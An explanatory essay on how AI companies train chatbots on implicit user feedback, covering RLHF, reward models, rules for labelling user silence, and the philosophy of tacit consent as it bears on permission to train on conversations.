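# Training AI on user approval, and the risks of treating silence as consent

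## Learning from approval, and two meanings given to silence

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems adjust their models partly based on how people respond to them. Some responses are deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Much of the rest is ordinary behaviour, such as copying a paragraph, keeping a suggested edit, asking the same question again or returning the next day. Most users give no explicit feedback on most answers, so a company that wants to learn from them has to decide what their silence says about the answer. It also has to decide whether it may train on the conversation at all, and users often haven't said whether they consent to that either.

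On Monday evening, a user asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the paint has faded, and describes the dispute in some detail. They read the answer and close the app without leaving a rating. On Tuesday they come back and ask for a soup recipe.

The company may hold a fairly full record of this. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, the company collects users' prompts and uploaded files, the features they use and actions they take, any feedback they submit on responses, the dates and times of access, and details of their device and location. Such a record would include Monday's question and Tuesday's return, with no rating between them.

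When a user doesn't complain about a chatbot's answer and comes back the next day, the company can draw two conclusions. The first is that the user approved of the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a training system for Meta's chatbot and list a return the next day among the signals a developer could use, though they chose heart reactions for their own system. The second is that the company may train on the conversation, since the user never turned training off. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

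### Approval and permission

Approval is a user's favourable judgement of a particular output. Permission is a user's agreement to let a company use their data for a stated purpose, in this case training.

Approval and permission can each exist without the other. Suppose Monday's answer was good, and the user approved of it after quoting it to the landlord and getting the deposit back. But they had described a private quarrel, had never opened the settings page, and would have refused if asked whether the exchange could be used for training. A company could correctly infer from this user's silence that they approved of the answer, but not that they gave permission to train on it.

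Now suppose the user had read the data settings a week earlier and deliberately left training on to help improve the product. Monday's answer relied on the law of another country. The user noticed, gave up and rang a tenants' advice line. They returned on Tuesday with an unrelated question about soup. This time the company has permission to train on the conversation, but the user did not approve of Monday's answer. If the company counts the return visit as a success, it will train its model to give similar bad answers.

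Better statistics may reduce wrong guesses about approval, which are measurement errors. They can't remedy a wrong guess about permission, because each further conversation taken from an unwilling person wrongs that person again.

Even deliberate feedback can be treated as consent to training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation attached to that click. A thumbs-down therefore counts as both disapproval of the answer and permission to use the conversation, though a person who presses it in annoyance may intend only to express disapproval.

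Ratings and thumbs up or down are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone else infers a judgement, such as a click, a copy, a rephrased request or a return visit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that users have to interrupt what they are doing to give explicit feedback, while implicit feedback accumulates in the logs. Follow-up messages can also carry implicit feedback, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from the user's next message, whose meaning depends on the conversation around it.

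Silence is the absence of any reaction that bears on the quality of the output. Moving on to another request counts as silence, so Monday's answer met with silence. A company that treats Tuesday's request for soup as a verdict on Monday's answer is relying on its own assumption, because the request has no bearing on the law of deposits. Reading silence as disapproval is no safer, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, a person may find an answer useful and not copy it.

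Users rarely give explicit verdicts. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 40.40% were new requests. The new requests include substantial rewordings of the original question, perhaps because the first answer had failed the user, so the 40.40% somewhat overstates how often users moved on without commenting on the previous answer.

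### How a model learns from judgements

The usual way to train AI on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's judgements of its outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would approve of an output. Finally, they train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

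The judgements may be ratings, say from 1 to 5, but comparisons are more common. A person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The two outputs, labelled with that choice, form a preference pair. People generally find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. However, the label only shows which answer was preferred, and both may be wrong, as Lambert notes.

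A reward model is typically a language model with a small addition that turns its internal state into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give about 0.73, because only the difference matters.

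Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the reward model receives a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the label favours A and about 1.31 if it favours B. The push on the score difference is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label that contradicts the current scores pushes nearly three times as hard as one that agrees with them. This is true whether the surprising label reveals something new about what people like or was entered by mistake.

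In the third step the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their alternative, is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average r(output) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

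KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on outputs fairly similar to those in its training data.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as an alternative. It relies on the fact that, under this objective, the difference in reward between two outputs can be written in terms of how much the trained model has raised or lowered the probability of each relative to the starting model. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

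The user with the deposit dispute saw only one answer, so there is no pair to compare, and they didn't rate it. Developers can do without pairs by scoring each answer on its own. Han and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer will receive a heart, using examples labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for none. But an answer that drew no reaction still needs a label before it can enter the training data.

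### Why companies turned from annotators to users

The most obvious reason to train on user behaviour is cost. Lambert puts a single human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000. *Users as Annotators* (2025) likewise describes the full-time annotation teams at large developers as costly and limited in scale. User behaviour is a by-product of running the service. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples from Meta's production traffic; at Lambert's lower price, a million paid comparisons would cost about a million dollars. The two kinds of data are not equivalent, because a paid comparison contains a person's judgement, while nine-tenths of Meta's examples recorded only that no one had left a heart.

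Price alone probably would not lead a company to collect preference labels from its users, because labels from another AI model are cheaper, at less than a cent each by Lambert's estimate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Lambert also says that companies still regard human data as a major advantage over their competitors.

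Besides being cheap, user conversations offer scale and realism. Jin and colleagues argue that annotated data grow only as fast as the labelling budget, whereas conversations grow with use, and that annotators judge isolated requests in an artificial setting. To test whether real requests are more varied, they sampled 500 requests from each of several datasets and measured the average distance in meaning between requests in each sample. Real requests from WildChat scored 0.865, while two widely used annotated collections, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, scored 0.751 and 0.848. WildChat is clearly more varied than HH-RLHF but only slightly more varied than HelpSteer2, so variety alone seems a fairly weak argument for training on user conversations.

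A better argument is that the model learns from users' own judgement. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues object that real users' goals and values often differ from theirs. The tenant knows what they were trying to find out on Monday, while an annotator would have to guess. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, makes a related point about Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments, but Cursor's engineers found the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real use removes the need to simulate the person.

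Users' reactions are also more current than purchased labels. Preference labels help most when they concern outputs from the current model or a closely related one, according to Lambert, and a typical vendor contract delivers its labels over about six weeks. Users react to the deployed model itself, and their reactions begin to arrive as soon as they use it.

Companies that rely on users' judgments have less control over the quality of those judgments. *Users as Annotators* points out that nobody pays or obliges users to judge consistently, and experts cannot check every verdict. Companies also cannot simply ask for more ratings, because frequent requests for feedback made users less satisfied in earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues. Developers of search engines and recommender systems faced a similar shortage of ratings and used clicks instead. Chatbot users seldom have anything to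 click on, which is partly why chatbot developers have turned to whether users copy responses, send follow-up messages or come back.

### From behaviour to a changed model

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses to its work. Software on the user's machine records these responses. Cursor's data systems turn billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) into reward signals, and the training system uses these to calculate how to change all the model's weights. The engineers test the new version for regressions and release it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours.

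The log for Monday's answer shows a question about a deposit, no rating, and a visit the next day. The conversation could go further only with permission. A labelling rule would then convert the record into a 1 or a 0, or discard it, based on a guess about whether the user approved. The reward model would train on that label along with many others. Because the model generalises, a 1 would slightly raise the score of other answers that resemble Monday's, including answers to people with quite different landlords.

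Training then uses those scores to change the chatbot. In Han and colleagues' system, the language model writes four candidate answers to a request, and the training procedure uses the reward to select one and updates the model towards it. A single user's label has a tiny effect on the model, but the updated version goes out to everyone, including people who opted out of training. If a chatbot were updated as often as Cursor updates its model, a return visit on Tuesday morning could contribute to a new version by Tuesday night.

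## When silence counts as consent

Most citizens have never promised to obey their government, so political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people can consent without saying so. A company that trains on users' conversations because they never turned training off relies on much the same idea.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The best-known defence of tacit consent is in the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that only a person's own consent can subject them to a government. Someone who expressly agrees to join a society becomes a full member of it, but merely enjoying part of a government's territory counts as tacit consent, whether by owning land there, taking a lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". The traveller need not say or intend anything, and Locke concedes that simply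 being in the country is, in effect, enough.

Locke, however, limited the effects of tacit consent. The landowner's duty to submit "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so one who sells it is free to join another country, and a foreigner can live under a country's laws for life without becoming a member. This argument would give a chatbot company fairly little support. Its users would have to follow the service's rules only while they used it, but a model trained on their conversations would still keep the effects after they left.

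The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country can imply consent only if a person believes the matter depends on their choice. Most people think they owe allegiance by birth, and Hume thought it absurd to infer a choice from people who would deny having made one. Many also had no real option of leaving, such as a poor peasant or artisan who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on small wages. Hume compared such a person to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man's staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority, because he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

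Hume thought tacit consent was possible. The truest example, he wrote, is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler, government and laws. Unlike the man on the ship, the settler knew the terms in advance and could have stayed away. Chatbot users can leave a service more safely than the man could leave the ship, though leaving has drawbacks. It is less clear that they know the terms. A user who has never heard of a training setting does not think that training depends on their choice, so by Hume's test their inaction does not imply consent.

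### Chairman Jones's meeting

The American philosopher A. John Simmons tried to work out when silence is consent in a 1976 article, "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation", and revised his account in a 1979 book, *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. In the book, he says that to consent is to give another person a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and that you must do it intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily. This definition fits permission to train quite well, since a user who gives permission lets the company do something with their conversation that it otherwise should not do.

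In Simmons's example, Chairman Jones announces at a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether there are any objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented to the change and must attend on Tuesday. Their consent is tacit only in that they expressed it by keeping quiet, and it binds them as firmly as a show of hands would.

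For silence to count in this way, Simmons requires five things:

- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
- The person has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A member who slept through the announcement has not consented. Silence also isn't consent if Jones accepts objections only from people who can do a perfect back handspring, or if Jones is also the local magistrate and imprisons anyone who objects. But members who stay quiet because Jones makes them a little nervous, or because they want a lift to the station afterwards, have still consented.

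Simmons also separates consent as an attitude from consent as an act, which closely matches the difference between approval and permission. The attitude is favouring something, while the act changes what other people are entitled to do, however the person consenting feels about it. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the 1976 article, gives the example of someone who consents because they would be embarrassed to be the only one objecting, and so gives permission without approving. Simmons thinks that confusing the two is one of the main reasons philosophers have found tacit consent to government where there is none, such as in voting.

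### How diplomats adopt decisions by silence

Diplomats have a formal version of Jones's question, known as the silence procedure. Under the rules of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2006), the chair proposes at a meeting to adopt a decision by silence and names the exact time when the silence will end. Any state's representative can object to using the procedure at that meeting. If none does, the secretariat issues the text, and a single written objection or amendment before the deadline stops the decision. The chair must then tell all the states in writing whether the decision passed.

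The OSCE adopted these rules by the same method. On 25 October 2006 its Permanent Council recommended that ministers approve them through a silence procedure ending at noon on 1 November. The rules passed, and Russia attached a statement calling them a "useful, even if modest, step" and asking for further work. Russia let the rules take effect, but its silence alone would have been a poor guide to how much it liked them.

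States do sometimes object. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the UN General Assembly's decision 74/544 (2020) allowed its president to circulate draft decisions that would pass if no state objected within a set period of at least 72 hours. That June the president circulated a draft on how to hold votes when the Assembly could not meet, with a deadline of 10 a.m. on 19 June. A UN General Assembly letter (June 2020) then notified member states that at least one state had objected.

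This procedure meets all of Simmons's conditions, at least formally. Governments know what they are deciding and by when, and they can object with one letter. A state that objects may look obstructive, but in most cases this is probably a minor consequence. Unlike chatbot users, diplomats are also paid to read such notices.

### Four acts as permission to train

Companies could try to count several kinds of action or inaction as permission. The table compares four of them with Simmons's conditions, treating the period for objecting and its deadline as a single condition.

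| Act | Does the person know that the company is asking to train? | Do they have a definite time to object? | Can they object easily? | Can they object without serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a result | No | No | Only if they find a setting elsewhere | Usually |
| Leaving an answer unrated | No | No | Only if they find a setting elsewhere | Usually |
| Continuing after a change of terms | Only if they saw a notice that mentioned training | Only if the notice gave a date | Yes, if it offered a simple way to refuse | Depends on whether refusing means leaving |
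| Renewing a subscription | Only if the renewal request mentioned training | Yes, until the renewal date | Yes, if they can refuse training and still renew | Depends on whether refusing means cancelling |

Someone who clicks a search result wants to see a page. Simmons accepts that nearly any act can express consent if a shared convention gives it that meaning, but no such convention makes a click an agreement to training. The click is much like travelling on Locke's highway, in that the person enjoys a benefit and someone else interprets this as consent.

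An unrated answer is even weaker evidence of permission, because the rating buttons are for judging the answer's quality. They are also a bad way to object to training, since OpenAI may treat even a thumbs-down as permission.

Users who keep using a service after its terms change can be giving real permission, if the company behaves like Chairman Jones. Suppose it shows each user a short notice that from 1 March it will train on their conversations, with a button to refuse, and lets those who refuse carry on as before. A user who reads this and does nothing has consented. If the company instead posts the revised terms on a page that few people visit, most users have not consented, like the board member who slept through the announcement.

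Whether silence counts as consent is harder to judge when users see the notice but can refuse only by leaving. Simmons discusses the philosopher Joseph Tussman, who argued that staying in a country can be voluntary even though emigrating is unpleasant, because inconvenience is not necessity. Simmons answers that people cannot take their home, family and friends with them, so leaving may be a small disaster. Most chatbot users would lose far less by leaving, so Tussman's argument is more convincing for chatbots than for countries. But it helps a company only if its users know about the change.

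A subscription renewal has a definite date and a clear question, but the question is usually about money. Consent covers only what someone proposed. Silence gave Jones the right to move the meeting, but Jones could not cite it as agreement to a pay cut. A subscriber who pays for another month has agreed to the charge, but has agreed to training only if that was part of the renewal request. If the subscription renews automatically and the subscriber has forgotten it, even agreement to the charge is doubtful.

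### The same acts as approval

Simmons meant his conditions to test whether silence gives permission, but they also help in judging whether it is evidence of approval. If people did not know that someone was treating their behaviour as a verdict, or found it hard to express disapproval, their silence has other likely explanations. Meeting the conditions would rule out those explanations but would not prove approval, as Russia's lukewarm statement shows.

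People generally click on a search result before reading the page, so a click shows at most that the title looked promising. Few people think of clicking as voting. They can easily press the back button afterwards, but no one has asked them to treat this as an objection or given them a set period in which to object.

Leaving an answer unrated comes closer to meeting some of the conditions. A thumbs-down takes a second and has almost no downside for the user, so dissatisfied users could easily object. But they have no particular reason to, since nobody is waiting for their verdict, there is no deadline, and they may not know that the company will draw a conclusion if they say nothing. Jones's board members knew that the meeting would move unless they spoke, whereas the tenant who closed the app on Monday had no warning that silence would have any effect.

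Continued use after a change of terms is almost no evidence of whether a particular answer was good. Even with a clear notice, a deadline and an easy way to refuse, the user would be deciding whether to accept the terms.

Renewal is the best evidence of approval among the four acts, if the subscriber renews deliberately. They have a deadline, they know they are deciding whether the service is worth its price, and cancelling may be easy. However, they are judging the service as a whole. The tenant might renew because the soup recipes are excellent and still think the advice about the deposit was useless.

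### Well-known practices and fair play

Simmons's conditions may seem too formal for everyday life. A patient who rolls up a sleeve when the nurse brings the needle has agreed to the injection, although nobody announced a period for objections. In a script for faculty meetings at Hampden-Sydney College, the chair says "Without objection", pauses, and declares a motion adopted. Everyone present knows what the pause is for. People don't need a notice to explain a practice this familiar, and constant requests for express consent would waste their time and probably teach them to agree without reading.

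Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke on partly similar grounds. Davis treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can overturn. A company could argue that most people now know that online services learn from their users, so it can presume that a silent user agrees until the user indicates otherwise.

The philosopher Joseph Raz relaxes a different part of Simmons's account. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* describes a park where a notice lists rules that anyone who enters must follow. People enter to enjoy the park rather than to take on obligations. Raz holds that behaviour can still be consent if the person believes that it will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it this way. A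 user who knows about a training policy and keeps chatting might therefore consent even if they only want a recipe. A user who doesn't know about the policy lacks the necessary belief, so a company can't use Raz's account to claim that user's consent.

I think the appeal to common knowledge works better for some data than for others.

Many people probably expect a search engine to count clicks, but fewer may expect a chatbot company to train on a user's account of a private quarrel. Treating silence as consent is reasonable only if users who stay silent usually do consent. A company can check this by asking a sample of its users whether they know about the training and agree to it. If most say no, presuming consent is unreasonable, however common the practice is in the industry.

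Another argument does not depend on consent. Simmons notes that many writers think someone who joins a baseball game must accept the umpire's decisions, even if they never agreed to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls explained such duties by a principle of fair play, under which people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme must do their share. Chatbot users, including those who have opted out, benefit from models trained on other people's conversations, so perhaps they owe their own conversations in return.

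But Rawls's version requires a just scheme whose benefits depend on nearly everyone cooperating. A chatbot can improve without nearly everyone's conversations, and users may reasonably doubt that they owe a duty of fairness to a company that sells the result. Even if they do owe one, Simmons's distinction between having a duty to share and having agreed to share still applies. The company would have a good reason to ask users for permission, but it would not yet have their permission.

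### Judging data use by its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposes a different standard from consent. Her theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in a 2004 article and developed in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where it takes place. Applying it means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is passed on. A doctor may share test results with a specialist who is treating the same patient, because people expect this of medicine. Selling the results to the patient's employer would violate those expectations, and a clause in a form that the patient signed without reading would not obviously make the sale acceptable.

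This approach has advantages over asking for consent. It can protect people who accepted terms they never read, and it spares them questions about uses they already expect and don't mind. It also explains why the same silence seems acceptable in one case and troubling in another. When a search engine uses clicks to rank its results, the information stays close to the purpose for which the person used the service. But a company that trains on the tenant's story takes details the tenant gave to get advice and uses them to help shape a model that answers strangers.

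Chatbots have few settled norms. The tenant could expect confidentiality if Monday's exchange resembled a call to a tenants' advice line, but might expect the service to learn from it if the exchange was more like a web search. Nissenbaum allows new flows of information that serve a setting's purposes better than the old norms did, so a company could argue that training on real disputes leads to better advice for later tenants. It would need to show that the advice improves and that the improvement depends on using private details. Companies could also create the norm they rely on, since people come to expect whatever companies have done for long enough. Testing norms against the setting's purposes is partly a safeguard against this.

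Contextual integrity can replace permission as a standard for using data, but it can't establish whether a user approved of an answer. Using Monday's conversation could be entirely appropriate even if the answer in it was bad.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook tested whether emotions spread through its News Feed, the stream of friends' posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that the experiment lasted a week and involved 689,003 people. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user, but remained visible on the friend's own page. Control groups had a similar proportion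 of posts hidden at random.

The effects were tiny. When the software hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had opposite effects of similar size.

The researchers did not ask participants to consent to the experiment. They argued that software had counted the words without any researcher seeing the text, which was consistent with the Data Use Policy. Everyone accepts that policy before opening an account, and the researchers described this as "constituting informed consent for this research". *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research in the digital age, attributes the outrage that followed mainly to participants having agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and to the lack of meaningful outside ethical review.

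The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, responded with an editorial expression of concern by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. Under the Common Rule, the US rules for research on human subjects, informed consent and a chance to opt out are generally best practice. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Verma defended the editors' decision to publish, given the information they had, but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

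Accepting the policy clearly does not meet Simmons's conditions. Participants did not know they were being asked to join an experiment, and they had no period in which to refuse. The small effects and the automated word counts are relevant to how much harm the study did, but they do not make accepting a general policy the same as agreeing to this experiment.

The best defence is that such tests were an ordinary part of running a website. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) notes that Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that drew the most clicks, and argues that nobody would have objected if Facebook had manipulated emotions for purely internal reasons. That may well be true, but people can't object to an internal test they never hear about, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept the practice. Contextual integrity also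 suggests a difference between the two companies' tests. Changing a shade of blue doesn't affect how people communicate with each other, whereas Facebook withheld posts that people had written for their friends, to test whether the friends' moods would change.

In the Facebook experiment, people whose feeds lost positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as the control group. An engineer looking only at activity would have seen users carrying on almost as usual, but those users could hardly have approved of the change, because they did not know Facebook had made it.

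## How ordinary use is turned into training labels

Search engines learned from ordinary use long before chatbots did. Clicks may be the most important signal for training the models that rank search results, according to Chang and colleagues, who cite a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims. Joachims treated a click as a comparison between results rather than as approval of a page. If someone skipped the first two results and clicked the third, his method recorded only that the third looked better than the two above it. Results further down got no label, because the person may never have seen them.

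A chatbot usually shows one answer, so the user has nothing to pass over, and developers have to interpret other events.

### From an event to a label

Developers log an event, link it to an output, interpret it, assign a label, filter the labels and train on what remains. Coding tools make the early steps fairly easy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the training of Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types. RLinf is a framework for reinforcement learning, and its developers modified an open-source editor plugin to report what happens after each suggestion. The plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as not accepted if they edit something else or don't press Tab within ten seconds. The developers use these reports directly as rewards, without a reward model.

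A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore counted as having rejected the suggestion. RLinf's published test doesn't show whether this matters, because the team had too few real users and used an AI model to score the suggestions instead.

Developers also choose the size of the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25. Showing a suggestion then earns a positive reward on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

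Chatbot logs are harder to link. The service behind WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, recorded separate turns from people who had no accounts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) joined the turns into conversations by comparing earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. They sometimes had to relax the IP match because some people's addresses changed partway through a conversation.

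A program that labels each answer by the user's next message can mislabel an answer even when the conversation is assembled correctly. If the tenant types Tuesday's soup request into Monday's chat, the program will treat it as the response to the advice about the deposit. If the tenant opens a new chat, Monday's answer has no next message and usually gets no label. The second case is more common in WildChat, where only about 41% of conversations have more than one turn.

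Most recent systems use a language model to interpret the user's next message. *WildFeedback* (2024), which built a dataset this way from WildChat, compares GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators. When GPT-4 marked a message as dissatisfied, the annotators agreed 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the messages that they considered dissatisfied. A user can therefore complain and still end up in the same category as users who said nothing. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another.

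*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a recent method that doesn't use labels. It shows the model the user's follow-up message and measures how this changes the probabilities the model gives to each word of its earlier answer. Training then moves the model towards the changed probabilities. A follow-up with no feedback on the answer, such as a request for soup, should change them very little, so this method may handle silence better than one that has to pick a label.

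### Rules for silence

A developer who uses labels needs a rule for answers that get no reaction. In Meta's heart data, Han and colleagues gave every answer without a heart a label of 0, which treats silence as disapproval. But a satisfied user may not react, and Wang and colleagues propose a statistical correction for this.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) took almost the opposite approach in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. They had a model play a game in which a person describes several abstract shapes and the model selects them from a set of ten. Afterwards, the original version of the model read each conversation and judged whether the person's next message after the model's move was positive or negative. Its instructions list typical signs of positive feedback, which include saying "good" or "yes" and choosing to "simply move on to the next stage".

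This rule makes sense in the game. A player wins only when the model has selected every target and nothing else, so someone who moves on to the next shape probably thinks the last selection was right. The tenant, however, could ask for soup whether or not the deposit advice was correct. Chen and colleagues left out the last selection in each game because no message followed it. They found that people had judged more than 90% of the positively labelled selections positive or neutral. Over six rounds of training on the positive examples, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%.

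Writing tools can also count silence as approval. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a user changes a model's draft and treats that amount as a penalty. An unchanged draft is an "empty edit" with a penalty of zero, the best possible result. This is reasonable if the user sent the draft, but a user who gave up and closed the window may also have left it unchanged.

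The most cautious rule is to discard silence. Kongsilp (2026) tested this rule in *Learning through Discernment* with small language models that shopped for a simulated customer by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to go well. A separate model read the customer's reaction. If the customer said nothing, said "hmm" or left, the shopping model did not train on that attempt.

Kongsilp found that clear verdicts were hard to recognise. An early version of the reaction reader classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version also mislabelled polite give-ups as successes, and three of its five runs collapsed after the shopping model trained on those failures. A third version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes.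 They then declined slowly, although the lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of lessons, so discarding silence protects a model from bad labels but leaves it little to learn from.

A developer can also have the labelling model supply a missing label based on its own opinion of the answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allowed this for some unclear messages. The table compares these rules and applies each to Monday's answer, assuming the tenant's next message in the same chat is the request for soup.

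| Silence counts as | Used by | Rule | Result for Monday's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | Han and colleagues | Label an answer 0 if it has no heart | 0 |
| Disapproval | RLinf | Reject a suggestion if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds | Rejected, if a similar deadline applied to chat |
| Approval | Chen and colleagues | Treat moving on as positive | Positive |
| Approval | Misra and colleagues | Give an unedited draft a cost of 0 | Cost of 0, if the answer were a draft |
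| Nothing | Kongsilp | Learn only from a clear verdict | No label |
| The labelling model's opinion | Peng and colleagues | If the message is unclear, optionally judge the answer itself | Positive, negative or no label |

### The people in WildChat

Much of the research on follow-up messages, including *WildReward*, relies on WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues built by offering free access to chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first public version contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024.

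WildChat's users gave permission much more clearly than most chatbot users do. Before starting a chat, they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm a second message. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the second message: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Researchers did not have to infer permission from silence, but the users probably did not expect them to later treat their next question as a grade for the previous answer.

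The users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free service with no login may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries without access to ChatGPT, and people who wanted to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests. Zhao and colleagues found that 10.46% of user messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity detectors. OpenAI's detector alone flagged 6.05%, about twice the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a comparable collection. Most of the flagged messages were sexual.

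Peng and colleagues used a later, larger release of the data, WildChat-4.8M, which has a different problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses towards the end of the period it covers, and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that did not look like conversation. Peng and colleagues list filters for language, length and type of request, but no cut-off date.

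### How WildReward turned follow-up messages into scores

Peng and colleagues wanted to train a reward model without paid comparisons. They kept only English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that involved images, outside documents or tools such as web search. They also removed very short requests and conversations with more than 20 earlier turns.

They then sampled 10,000 follow-up messages and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to sort them. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read 200 of the sorted messages themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other neutral messages were relevant follow-up questions, which might suggest interest in the answer.

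For the full dataset, the labelling model sorted messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. "This code doesn't run" counts as error correction. An excited question that builds on the answer counts as positive engagement, and a thank-you for solving the problem counts as explicit satisfaction.

Peng and colleagues dropped most of the neutral class, but first they relabelled some of its examples as positive. They reasoned that if a user praises one answer in a conversation, nearby answers on the same topic are probably good too. A neutral example became positive if its request was similar in meaning to one that had received positive feedback within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive examples. The researchers checked 20 of them and found that the reasoning held for 90%. With a sample this small,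 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, which would mean anywhere from a few hundred to more than 3,000 wrong labels.

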